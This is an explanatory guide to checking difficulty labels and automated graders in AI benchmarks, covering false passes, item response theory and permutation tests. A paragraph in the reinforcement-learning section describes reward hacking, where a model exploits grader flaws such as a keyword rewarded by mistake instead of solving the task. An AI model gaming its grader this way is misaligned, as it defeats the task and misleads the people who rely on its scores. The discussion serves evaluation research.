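# Checking Difficulty Labels and Rule-Based Graders in AI Benchmarks

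## What difficulty labels and graders do in a benchmark

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators use to measure and compare what AI models can do. Many benchmarks contain thousands of tasks, too many to mark by hand, so a program or another AI model does the marking. Many designers also label their tasks by difficulty, such as easy, medium or hard. Readers of the final score seldom look at the marking procedure or the difficulty labels, and both can be wrong. For example, models may easily solve a task labelled hard, and a marking program may accept a wrong answer.

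A *task* is a single problem with a defined input and a defined standard of success. The *reference answer* is the answer the designers consider correct. The *grader*, which some papers call a verifier, is the procedure that turns a response into a score. When the system being tested is an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a command line or a browser, the grader may inspect the state the agent leaves behind. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent can write "Your flight has been booked" without having booked anything, so the grader should look for a reservation in the database.

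A *difficulty tier* is a group of tasks with the same difficulty label. The *pass rate* is the share of attempts that the grader accepts, over the whole benchmark or within one tier. Model outputs vary from run to run, so Anthropic recommends several attempts at each task. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that people use the pass rate to answer two separate questions: how well a model does on the benchmark's tasks, and how well it would do on the larger population of similar tasks.

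### A twelve-question example

Suppose a team wants to know how well models diagnose server failures. It writes twelve questions, four in each of three difficulty tiers, and a grader of a few lines of code. This invented benchmark is much smaller than real ones. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026), for example, presents 754 cases of failure in cloud systems. *IRCopilot* (2025), a paper on automated responses to security incidents, lists layered difficulty levels among the requirements for a good benchmark in its field. One question from each tier shows how the invented benchmark works.

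| Tier | Question | Reference answer | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The web server has stopped writing files, and its log repeats "No space left on device". What is the cause? | The disk is full | disk, full |
| Medium | Since midnight, browsers have refused to connect to the shop, though every server passes its internal health checks. What is the cause? | The site's security certificate has expired | certificate, expired |
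| Hard | Checkout requests time out for six minutes every night at 02:00. Processor load and network traffic look normal. Attached are the job schedule and the database log. What is the cause? | The nightly backup job locks the orders table | backup, lock |

The grader converts each response to lower case and passes it if it contains all the keywords. OpenAI's evaluation tools, which the company is now retiring, offer the same check. Their documentation page, *Graders*, lists an operation named "ilike", which returns 1 if the response contains the reference text, regardless of case, and 0 otherwise.

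The team runs one model once through the twelve questions. The grader accepts its responses to all four easy questions, three of the medium ones and two of the hard ones. The model scores nine out of twelve, or 75%, and its pass rate falls from 100% to 75% to 50% across the tiers, as the designers hoped.

An engineer then reads the twelve responses and disagrees with two of the grader's results. The model answered the question about the shop with "The TLS cert ran out at midnight, so browsers no longer trust the site." That is correct, but the grader rejected it because it contains neither "certificate" nor "expired". The model answered the question about checkout with "A network switch is failing. Take a backup of the orders database, then lock the switch's configuration before you replace it." That diagnosis is wrong, but the grader accepted it because the response contains both keywords.

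A *false pass* is a wrong or missing solution that the grader accepts, and a *false fail* is a correct solution that it rejects. Judged against the engineer's reading, the twelve verdicts fall into four cells.

| | The response is correct | The response is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The grader accepts it** | True pass: 8 | False pass: 1 |
| **The grader rejects it** | False fail: 1 | True fail: 2 |

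*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, defines a rate for each kind of mistake. The false-pass rate is the probability that the grader accepts a response, given that the response is wrong. The false-fail rate is the probability that it rejects a response, given that the response is correct. Here the engineer found three wrong responses, one of which the grader accepted, and nine correct ones, one of which it rejected, so the rates are 1/3 and 1/9. The denominator matters because the same false pass is one of three wrong responses and one of nine passes, and authors report both figures under similar names.

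The model did answer nine questions correctly, so the two mistakes cancel in the total. But they distort the tier scores, which should be four out of four for medium and one out of four for hard.

### What the designers claim

A designer who labels a task hard is predicting that models will fail it more often than tasks labelled medium or easy. The label is a claim about models rather than a property of the task like its length, so real models' results can refute it. The prediction can be checked against the task's *empirical difficulty*, which is how often a stated set of models fails it. The set must be stated because a task that every small model fails may be easy for a large one. Measuring empirical difficulty requires little beyond the models' scores. In its report AI 800-3, NIST ran 22 leading models on three popular benchmarks and showed how a statistical model of the results can yield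 a difficulty estimate for each item.

The labels matter even to someone who reads only the overall score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to check that a benchmark's range of difficulty suits their purpose. If every model passes nearly everything, or nearly nothing, the scores don't show which models are better. By sorting tasks into difficulty tiers, the designer assures evaluators that the benchmark covers a range of difficulty.

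A pass from the grader is supposed to mean that the model solved the task. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, where the grader runs a suite of tests on the model's proposed change to the code. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those, so METR scaled its results to that baseline. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests.

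Some of the changes failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code, so their passes were false under any definition of "solved". Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and whether their passes were false depends on what the designer meant by "solved". The share of false passes may therefore be less than half. METR also notes that the models, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a single attempt and no feedback, unlike most human contributors.

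Whether a pass is false therefore depends on what the designer intended to test, which the designer has to state. In Cloud-OpsBench, GPT-5 named the right cause of a failure without gathering the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one of the two test systems and 29.4% on the other. These are true passes if the task is to name the cause, but if the task is to trace the fault, they are lucky guesses that a grader of final answers cannot distinguish from diagnoses. The invented benchmark requires only the cause, so a correct guess counts as solving the task.

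Graders also produce false fails, which can penalise good work. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a gap in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a common source of false fails in coding benchmarks, where tests written to validate one particular change reject other changes that solve the same problem. Anthropic recommends that designers write a reference solution for every task and run it through the grader, to prove that the task can be solved and that the grader will accept a correct answer. In the company's experience, when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task or its grader is usually broken.

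### Rules and models as graders

The keyword check is a *rule-based grader*, meaning fixed code that always gives the same verdict on the same input. The main alternative is to have a second language model mark the response, often against written criteria. Evaluators call this LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for "large language model".

A rule-based grader returns its score at once and at almost no cost. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, emphasises that the score is a known computation, so an engineer can work out what it rewards. Anyone can read the invented grader in a minute and see that it checks only for "backup" and "lock". A model used as a grader can't be inspected this way. Anthropic adds that model graders cost more than code, can give different verdicts on the same response, and need calibration against human markers.

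Rule-based graders are limited because they check the form of a response, not its meaning. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based graders for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, because a rule that compares strings and numbers can't match "180 minutes" to "3 hours" unless someone has written in the conversion. The graders rejected a larger share of correct answers when the models producing them were stronger, and they rejected more than 40% of correct answers to general science questions.

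In the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed, whether a grader tended to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depended on what it checked and who had built it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) roughly attributes the first error to rules and the second to model graders, and some measurements fit that description. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 competition mathematics problems in which a rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A mathematics grader compares one short answer with a reference, and few wrong answers match by accident. A keyword grader searches free text for fragments, which can appear for any reason, even in a sentence denying that the backup job had anything to do with the outage.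 The reliability of rules in mathematics is therefore poor evidence that keyword checks are reliable.

Language models are not a safe replacement for rule-based graders either, even though they can grasp meaning. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which model graders approved a response consisting of a single colon, and Huang and colleagues fooled them with empty characters and garbled text. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves the choice of grader to the evaluator, who should consider how complex the responses are. With either type, it asks that someone compare the automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

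### Who relies on labels and scores

People who compare models are the largest group. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports, alongside the technical staff who run the tests. A faulty grader can mislead them. Stanford AI Lab researchers examined GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found flaws in about 30 of the first 100 questions. Nearly all were grading faults, such as accepting "4" but not "$4.00". The model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the benchmark was repaired and second from the top afterwards. False passes also distort comparisons because, as NIST observes, a scoring loophole disadvantages models that follow the intent of the instructions.

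Researchers and forecasters who track progress over time look mainly at the hard tier, because that is where models still have room to improve. A rising pass rate there shows progress on hard tasks only if the tasks are hard and the passes are real. METR found that the share of code changes acceptable to maintainers grew about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests. METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference in growth shrank when it counted only the models that were the best of their time.

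Developers depend on graders more directly when they train models with reinforcement learning. The model produces many responses, a grader gives each one a score, called the *reward*, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI offers the same graders for evaluation and training, according to its documentation. In *reward hacking*, a model in training learns to earn a high reward by exploiting a weakness in the grader instead of doing the task. A false pass that would change a benchmark score by only one point can therefore teach a model to repeat the faulty response. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, who trained a model on arithmetic tasks with a grader that wrongly rewarded responses for the word "python". The model answered 85.6% of the problems correctly when trained with a sound grader, but only 0.6% when trained with the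 faulty one.

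## How difficulty labels are assigned

A designer can label a task's difficulty before any model attempts it, by judging the task itself, or afterwards, by counting how many models failed. The second kind of label automatically fits the results it was computed from, so testing it requires new results.

### Labels set before any model runs

The label that takes the least effort is the author's own judgement. In the invented server benchmark, the team called the full disk easy because an engineer can read the fault in the log, and the locked table hard because an engineer has to compare two documents to find it. Some benchmarks collect such judgements more formally. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) notes that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, averages two experts' ratings on a four-point scale. A designer who relies on experts assumes that whatever is hard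 for people is also hard for models, which may be wrong. For example, an engineer may rate a question hard because it depends on an obscure error code, while that code may appear in hundreds of forum posts in a model's training data.

Difficulty labels can also be based on the number of reasoning steps a question takes, rather than on opinion. The disk question takes one step, and the checkout question takes about three: finding what runs at 02:00, finding which table it touches, and connecting the lock to the timeouts. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, it completes three steps 73% of the time and six steps 53% of the time. This calculation assumes that the steps are about equally hard and that the model has to take them, but a model that has learned to blame nightly timeouts on backups can skip all three steps of the checkout question.

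Designers can also base labels on how long people take to solve a problem. This works well when people spend that time reasoning, but an engineer may spend an hour reading a log that a model processes in seconds. The human solve rate, the share of people who answer correctly, avoids this issue but depends on who tried. A problem that half the entrants to a school contest solve is probably easier than one that half the finalists in a national olympiad solve.

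Other labels come from the structure of the task. Question writers can add steps to a question and change nothing else. In the checkout question, the backup job could start a second job that holds the lock, while the fault, the documents and the form of the answer stay the same. If the pass rate drops between the two versions, the added step is the likely cause. Comparing the disk and checkout questions would not isolate a cause in this way, because they differ in almost everything. ConsisEval, another benchmark that Ding and colleagues describe, uses such pairs, in which people or a program derive the hard problem from the easy one. The control is rarely perfect, since an extra step usually adds text. A question bank built this way also covers only one source of difficulty.

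*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) bases its difficulty tiers on biological classification. Its benchmark, Bio-VQA, has 1.86 million questions about images of animals and plants, for models that accept both images and text. One part asks the model to name the organism at each level of classification, from phylum, a very broad group, down to species. When the model must produce the name itself, the tier depends on how many images of that species or group appear in TreeOfLife-200M, the catalogue that supplied the photographs. Groups with fewer images are rated harder. The main text divides the list of groups into thirds. The appendix describes a finer rule that ranks birds only against birds and fish only against fish, and places the cuts so that each tier holds about the same number of questions.

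This rule cannot always separate questions by difficulty. For example, all birds belong to the same phylum, so none has a rarer phylum than another. When a set of questions has fewer than six different answers, Rayeed and colleagues pool all the kinds of organism. If there are still too few answers, they exclude the questions from the comparison of tiers.

Multiple-choice questions have a separate rule because the options change the task. The models were right 3.9% of the time on average when they had to give an organism's common name without options, and 64.5% when they had four options and the same photographs. The rule counts the levels from the correct answer up to the narrowest group it shares with each wrong option, and the smallest count sets the difficulty. A count of one makes the question hard, two makes it medium, and three or more makes it easy.

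Suppose the photograph shows a green treefrog, and the wrong options are a barking treefrog, an American toad and a salamander. The barking treefrog belongs to the same genus, one level above species, so the question is hard. If a second salamander replaces the barking treefrog, the closest wrong option is the toad, which shares only the order, three levels above species. The question is then easy, although the photograph and the answer are the same. MedConceptsQA, a medical benchmark, similarly bases difficulty on the distances between codes in a medical vocabulary.

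These rules don't rely on anyone's judgment, and anyone can recompute the labels. But they depend on the assumptions that a catalogue's contents resemble the models' training data and that related species look alike. Either assumption can be wrong for a particular model or organism.

When a language model writes the tasks, a designer can ask it for a hard question and label the result "hard", so the label records what the designer requested. This assumes that the model can predict which problems other models would get wrong, and that it makes the problem itself harder rather than using longer sentences and rarer words. Models can also label problems that people wrote. OlympicArena, a benchmark of reasoning problems, uses language models to sort its problems into three levels by the abilities they require, from recalling facts to logical or visual reasoning. But when Ding and colleagues had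 GPT-4 Turbo rank 2,000 pairs of problems by difficulty, its rankings matched people's poorly on science and common-sense questions.

### Labels computed from results

The other kind of difficulty label is based on recorded passes and failures. *CUDA Beaver* (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 213 broken programs written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors. A model receives the broken program and its error messages and has up to five attempts to repair it, with feedback after each failure. Under the default settings, a repair passes if the program gives correct results and runs at least 0.7 times as fast as a reference version. Li and colleagues tested six models and sorted the tasks by the results.

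| Tier | Rule | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | All six models solve it, in two attempts or fewer on average | 12 |
| L2 | All six models solve it, in more than two attempts on average | 0 |
| L3 | Three to five models solve it | 48 |
| L4 | One or two models solve it | 57 |
| L5 | No model solves it | 91 |

Five tasks have no tier because the six models' runs did not cover them.

The second tier is empty because all six models solved each of the 12 easiest tasks at the first attempt. Some models solved the 105 tasks in L3 and L4 and others didn't, which counts against Li and colleagues' interpretation that tasks are either easy or hard, with no smooth gradient between. The results better fit the narrower conclusion that, on this benchmark, when even the weakest model could repair a program, the others did so at the first attempt. The number of attempts therefore gave no information beyond the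 number of solvers, at least for these 12 tasks.

The fifth tier is deliberately large to leave room for stronger models. Li and colleagues say they admitted a task only if at least one model on their panel had repaired it correctly, yet none of the six models solved any of these 91 tasks. The speed requirement may explain part of the discrepancy, if some of the earlier repairs were correct but slow. Without an explanation, readers can't tell how many of the tasks are very hard and how many are impossible under the rules.

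Computed tiers depend on the conditions of the run as well as on the models. When Li and colleagues raised the speed requirement from none to 1.5 times the reference, the pass rate of the strongest model, GPT-5.4, fell from 55.5% to 15.5%. Many of the broken programs would have moved to a harder tier even though the programs themselves hadn't changed.

A count of solvers also doesn't show how capable they were. If only strong models attempt one task and only weak models attempt another, the two tasks can have the same pass rate but very different difficulty. The same problem arises when comparing results from a school contest and a national olympiad, and examiners have a standard method for dealing with it.

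### Item response theory

*Item response theory* is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question (the "item") from the same set of results. A common version gives the probability that a model answers a task correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Ability and difficulty share one scale, so the formula can subtract b from θ. It multiplies the difference by a and converts the product into a probability, which is one half when ability equals difficulty.

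Suppose the checkout question has difficulty b = 1 and separation a = 1.5.

| | Weak model, θ = −0.5 | Strong model, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, θ − b | −1.5 | 1 |
| Gap multiplied by a | −2.25 | 1.5 |
| P(correct) | 1 / (1 + exp(2.25)) = 0.10 | 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) = 0.82 |

The weak model should succeed about 10% of the time and the strong model about 80%. If a were 0.5, they would succeed 32% and 62% of the time. The task's difficulty, b, would be the same, but a pass would be much weaker evidence of which model was better.

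Longer versions of the formula account for guessing and for an upper limit on success. A model that guesses at random among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, so the curve should level off at 0.25 instead of zero. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes this guessing rate and adds an upper limit called feasibility, the highest success rate that even a very able model can reach on the item. A grader that rejects some correct answers would lower that limit.

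The fit needs a table with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for a pass or a fail. A program estimates both the abilities and the difficulties by searching for the values that make the observed table most probable, often with a prior assumption about how the values are spread. The scale has no natural zero, so the analyst has to fix one, for example by setting the average ability to 0. A difficulty of 1 in one study is therefore not comparable with a difficulty of 1 in another unless the studies share models or tasks.

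If every model attempts every task, guessing has no effect, and a is the same for every task, the formula ranks tasks in the same order as a count of the models that solved each one. It improves on the count when different models attempted different tasks, or when some tasks separate models better than others. It also places tasks on a continuous scale rather than in a few tiers.

The models in the table must differ in ability. Zhou and colleagues collected results from 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, and included four weak models because strong ones alone would have solved most items and revealed little about the items' difficulty. If every model passes a task, the results can't show whether it is slightly easy or trivially easy. The best-fitting difficulty then goes to minus infinity, or to plus infinity if every model fails, unless a prior assumption keeps it finite. In Li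 and colleagues' benchmark, CUDABeaver, 103 of the 208 tiered tasks have this problem.

The number of models also matters, because with 12 models, each item's four properties must be estimated from at most 12 pass-or-fail results. Zhou and colleagues refitted their model on random subsets of the items, and the new difficulty estimates correlated with the original ones at between 0.74 and 0.95. This suggests that the estimates are fairly stable when the set of items changes, but they did not vary the set of models in this check. Their estimates apply only to the items in the table, so a new item requires a new fit.

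Easy2Hard-Bench, by Ding and colleagues, consists of six datasets in which every problem has a difficulty score between 0 and 1, with a margin of uncertainty. For three existing question sets, on school mathematics, science and common sense, they fitted item response models to the results of thousands of language models on a public leaderboard. They tried versions with one to four parameters and found that the simplest worked best, with an allowance for guessing where needed.

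The difficulty labels in the other three datasets come from records of human performance. For mathematics competitions, Ding and colleagues used the percentage of students who solved each problem. On the resulting scale, a question about two people frosting cupcakes scores 0.13, and one about the number of distinct integers that can fit in a 16-by-16 table scores 0.78. For programming contests and chess puzzles, they used Glicko-2, a rating system of the kind used for chess players, and treated each attempt as a game between the person and the problem. The person wins by solving the problem, and a problem that strong players fail to solve gets a high rating. Unlike the standard item response model, Glicko-2 also allows for people improving over time.

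To test the difficulty scores that came from language models, the study compared them with human judgments. Fifty participants judged which problem was harder in 100 pairs from each dataset, with five votes on each pair. The scores agreed best with the votes on school mathematics. Many participants said they couldn't easily rank the pairs of science and common-sense questions, so the weaker agreement there may be due to unreliable votes as much as unreliable scores.

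Ding and colleagues then tested six leading models of 2024, though they could not test the three proprietary ones on the science and common-sense questions. Accuracy mostly fell as difficulty rose, by amounts that varied considerably between models and datasets. The one reversal was that Claude 3 Opus did better on the more complex chess puzzles, whose difficulty scores came from human players. Item response theory assumes a single ability governs all the tasks, so that whatever is harder for one test-taker is harder for all. The reversal suggests this assumption doesn't always carry over from people to models.

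### The circularity dispute

Rayeed and colleagues object to computed labels as circular. They "never define an item as hard just because models fail it". If they did, the finding that models do badly on hard items would be true by definition. Instead, they set every tier in the naming questions using the classification and the answer key, before looking at any model's output.

CUDABeaver assigns tasks to difficulty tiers by how many of the six evaluated models solved them, so all six score 100% on L1 and 0% on L5 by definition. This method also affects the middle tiers. GPT-5.4 passes 93.8% of L3 and 94.7% of L4, so L4 is no harder for it than L3. A task enters L4 only if one or two models solved it, and for 54 of the 57 tasks, GPT-5.4 was one of those models.

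Chance also distorts the labels. Suppose 64 tasks are all equally hard, and each of six models has a 50% chance of passing each one. Under CUDABeaver's rules, about 41 tasks would land in L3 and 21 in L4, with one solved by all six models and one by none. The six models' average pass rate would be 61% in L3 and 29% in L4, a gap due entirely to chance. A seventh model with the same 50% chance would pass about half of the tasks in each tier.

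The objection to Rayeed and colleagues is that only results can show what is hard for models. Ding and colleagues, arguing along similar lines, prefer to base difficulty on records of who solved what rather than on features of the problem or the opinions of a few validators, because such records work in any field and place every problem on a continuous scale. Features can also mislead, since an objective rule based on rarity or step counts may have little to do with where models fail, and nobody would know until the models had been run.

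Rayeed and colleagues accept this in practice, since they use results to defend their own tiers. Across 18 general models and two configurations of a specialist one, average accuracy on the naming questions was 49.7% in the easy tier, 34.2% in the medium tier and 19.0% in the hard tier, and all 20 scored in that order. This is evidence for the tiers because the order could have been different. But it does not prove, as they claim, that a species' frequency in the training data controls how hard it is to classify. Their counts come from a catalogue, which is at best a proxy for most of these models' training data. A model that guesses common names without using the photograph will also do better on common species.

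Another part of Bio-VQA uses a model to set difficulty labels without making them circular, because the labels don't depend on the tested models' failures. The task is to decide whether two photographs show the same individual animal. Rayeed and colleagues use DINOv2, an image model, to measure how similar the photographs are. A pair is hard if two different animals look nearly identical, or if the same animal looks different in each photograph. In 77 of 90 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was, as expected, highest on easy pairs, lower on randomly chosen pairs, and lowest on hard pairs.

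Both sides can therefore agree that designers should use results to test difficulty labels, but they disagree about whether designers may also use results to define them. Designers may do both, provided that they use different results for each. The designer computes the tiers from one set of models, freezes them, and then runs a *held-out* model, one that played no part in making the tiers. The luck and peculiarities of the first set of models don't carry over, so if the held-out model's scores still follow the order of the tiers, the cause must be the tasks or weaknesses that the models share.

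For example, Li and colleagues ran seven models on CUDABeaver but computed the difficulty tiers from only six, leaving out MiniMax-M2.7. The table compares MiniMax-M2.7's pass rates with those of the strongest and weakest of the six.

| Tier | GPT-5.4 | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| L3 | 93.8% | 39.6% | 37.5% |
| L4 | 94.7% | 0% | 5.3% |
| L5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

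The order also held for MiniMax-M2.7, although the way the tiers were built did not guarantee this. The drop from 37.5% to 5.3% is the most informative result because it rests on 105 tasks and separates two tiers that GPT-5.4's scores did not. The difference between L1 and L3 is much weaker evidence. L1 has only 12 tasks, and MiniMax-M2.7 solved six of them, so one more or one fewer would have changed its rate by about eight percentage points. A statistical test is needed to judge whether a difference of that size could be chance.

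Li and colleagues did not plan this as a test of the tiers. They added MiniMax-M2.7 late in their evaluation, and it turned out to be the weakest of the seven models. Its zero on L5 is unsurprising, since none of the six stronger models had solved any L5 task. Only a stronger model could show whether L5 contains solvable tasks that are harder than those in L4. A planned test would hold out several models, including at least one stronger than any used to set the tiers. It would also avoid close relatives of the models used to set the tiers, such as another version from the same family, because related models are likely to fail the same tasks and would make the tiers look more general than they are.

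## Testing whether difficulty tiers order model scores

On CUDABeaver, the held-out model MiniMax-M2.7 scored 12.5 points higher in L1 than in L3. That difference has a margin of error of about 31 points either way, so it is no evidence that L1 is easier. The 32-point difference between L3 and L4 has a margin of about 15 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A full test of difficulty tiers makes the same comparisons for several models, and the designer has to plan it before seeing any results.

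### Running the test

The designer first freezes the labels so that no result can influence them. For Bio-VQA, Rayeed and colleagues copied the same tiers into every model's results file so that missing answers couldn't shift a model's tier boundaries. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of English and Korean logic puzzles generated by a program. They adjusted the program's settings until one reference model passed about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium and 25% of the hard. They then froze the settings, and any later recalibration will count as a new version of the benchmark. They also checked the settings on newly generated puzzles, and the order held in all eight tasks they rechecked.

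The next step is to choose held-out models of varied strength. They should come from several developers, because some questions favor one family of models. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) examined 250 questions on which model families differed strongly and consistently. For 158 of them, the same family had the advantage in both halves of the data. Models that fail nearly every question are of little use, because their scores can't show an order. Choi and colleagues left three models out of this analysis because they scored below 3% overall. A designer should fix such a rule in advance, because otherwise it could be used to drop models whose scores don't follow the expected order.

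Each model then attempts each task several times. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a coding benchmark for agents, gave every model five attempts at every task and re-ran attempts lost to crashes, memory limits or connection errors. Without the re-runs, a task that often crashes the test machine would look hard. The designer should average each model's attempts into one score per task before doing any statistics, because five attempts at each of 50 tasks don't give 250 independent results.

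The designer can now compute each model's pass rate in each tier, with a confidence interval. The usual 95% interval relies on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for small tiers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks whose true pass rates they knew. With 100 tasks, the usual interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a model passes every task, the usual interval has zero width, as if the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which spans 84% to 100% when a model passes 20 out of 20 tasks.

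After testing the order, the designer reads the tasks whose results contradict their labels, such as a hard task that every model passes. *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026) measures a question's empirical difficulty by how many of 12 models miss it, but warns that many models may miss a question because it is ambiguous or because sources disagree. The order may also differ by subject. In *AraLingBench* (2025), a benchmark of Arabic linguistics, scores on syntax fell steadily as the labels got harder, but some hard questions on word structure were easier for models than the medium ones.

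### Why a count of models is weak evidence

A simple way to report the result is to count the models whose pass rates fall from easy to medium to hard. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, found this order in three of the twelve models tested on IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. To interpret such a count, we need to know how many models would show the same order if the labels were meaningless.

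Three pass rates can fall in six orders. If the tiers are the same size and the labels are random, each order is equally likely, apart from ties, so about one model in six will show the right order by luck. Unequal tier sizes change this figure because a smaller tier's pass rate varies more and is more often the highest or lowest of the three. With 100 tasks each in the easy and hard tiers but only 20 in the medium tier, the chance of the right order drops to about 9%. If the hard tier has 20 tasks and the other two have 100 each, the chance rises to about 20%.

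The models' results are not independent, because all the models attempt the same tasks. If they were independent, random labels would lead five or more of twelve models to show the right order only about 4% of the time, and a designer might treat five as convincing. But suppose the same tasks are hard for all twelve models. If random labels happen to put more of those tasks in the hard tier, all twelve models will show the right order. In this extreme case, that happens one time in six.

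Real models' failures are partly correlated. The twelve models on IndiaFinBench passed 80% of the questions on average. If they had failed independently and all questions were equally hard, all twelve would have passed about 28 of the same questions, but they passed 143. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. This overlap was greater among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

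Choi and colleagues report that pass rates fell from easy to hard in 255 of 300 combinations of model and task. If the labels were random, the easy tier would have the higher pass rate in about 150. The difference is large, but the 300 results come from 12 models attempting the same 25 sets of puzzles, so they provide much less information than 300 independent tests would.

### The permutation test

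A permutation test measures how often random labels would do as well as the real ones. The designer computes a statistic that is high when the tiers are in the right order, such as the pass rate on easy tasks minus the pass rate on hard tasks, averaged over the models. A program then shuffles the labels across the tasks thousands of times, keeping the number of tasks in each tier the same, and recomputes the statistic after each shuffle. The *p-value* is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as high as the real labels do. A small p-value means that luck is a poor explanation for the real labels' result.

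The invented server benchmark is small enough to run this test by hand. Its grader rejected three of the model's twelve answers: none in the easy tier, one in the medium tier and two in the hard tier. The hard tier had two more failures than the easy tier. Three failures can fall on twelve questions in 220 ways. In 24 of them, the tiers have zero, one and two failures, as observed. In another four, all three failures are in the hard tier, which makes the gap larger. Random labels would therefore produce a gap at least as large as the observed one in 28 of 220 cases, or 13%, so the falling pass rates of 100%, 75% and 50% are weak evidence that the tiers order the model's scores.

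Suppose three more models attempt the questions and fail the same three. All four models show the right order. If the models were treated as independent, the chance of this result by luck would appear to be about 1 in 7,000. In the permutation test, each question keeps all its results when its label changes, so the four models' scores change together. The p-value stays at 13%, as it should, because the extra models added no information about the labels.

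The test also accounts for the one-in-six problem, because the shuffles show how often the right order arises by luck, whatever the tier sizes. A designer who prefers to report the number of models whose scores fall in the right order can use that count as the test statistic.

Larger benchmarks have too many possible arrangements to list, so the program samples them. The usual formula is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that match or beat the real result) / (1 + number of shuffles)

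The added ones include the real arrangement among the possibilities, so p can never be zero. *UtilityBench* (2026) used this formula to test whether a language model and human raters agreed about how serious different errors are. None of 9,999 shuffles matched the real correlation, so p was 0.0001.

The program must shuffle whatever unit received the label. In Bio-VQA's naming questions, all questions with the same correct species or group share a tier, so the program should shuffle species or groups rather than single questions. Otherwise, a thousand questions about one common bird would count as a thousand separate pieces of evidence. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was three times as large after accounting for the grouping.

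A small p-value shows only that the labels have some relation to these models' results, not that every tier is in the right place. Pass rates of 90%, 50% and 60% on the easy, medium and hard tiers could produce a very small p-value even though the medium and hard tiers are reversed. The test also treats the models as fixed, so it gives no evidence about models the designer didn't run.

### How many tasks a tier needs

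The permutation test can't find an order that the benchmark is too small to reveal. A designer can estimate the necessary size from the margin of error on the gap between two tiers. For one model, with pass rates p₁ and p₂ and n tasks in each tier, Miller's formula for comparing separate samples gives

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Suppose the true pass rates are 80% and 70%, with 50 tasks per tier. The terms under the square root are 0.0032 and 0.0042, so the 95% margin is 1.96 × √0.0074 = 0.17. This margin of about ±17 percentage points is much larger than the 10-point gap. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it to ±10 points takes about 140 tasks per tier.

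Even with 140 tasks per tier, the measured gap will fall below 10 points about half the time, and the interval will then include zero. An 80% chance of detecting the gap requires about 290 tasks per tier. Wider gaps require far fewer tasks. With pass rates of 80% and 50%, about 40 tasks per tier give the same chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, includes a calculator for questions of this kind.

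Repeated attempts at each task reduce the uncertainty from a model's varying answers, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In an example of Miller's in which success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks, two attempts per task cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. If the same proportions applied here, the margin of ±17 would shrink to about ±14 with two attempts and ±12 with four. Testing more models doesn't replace adding tasks either, because every model's score depends on the same selection of tasks.

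### Measures of the order

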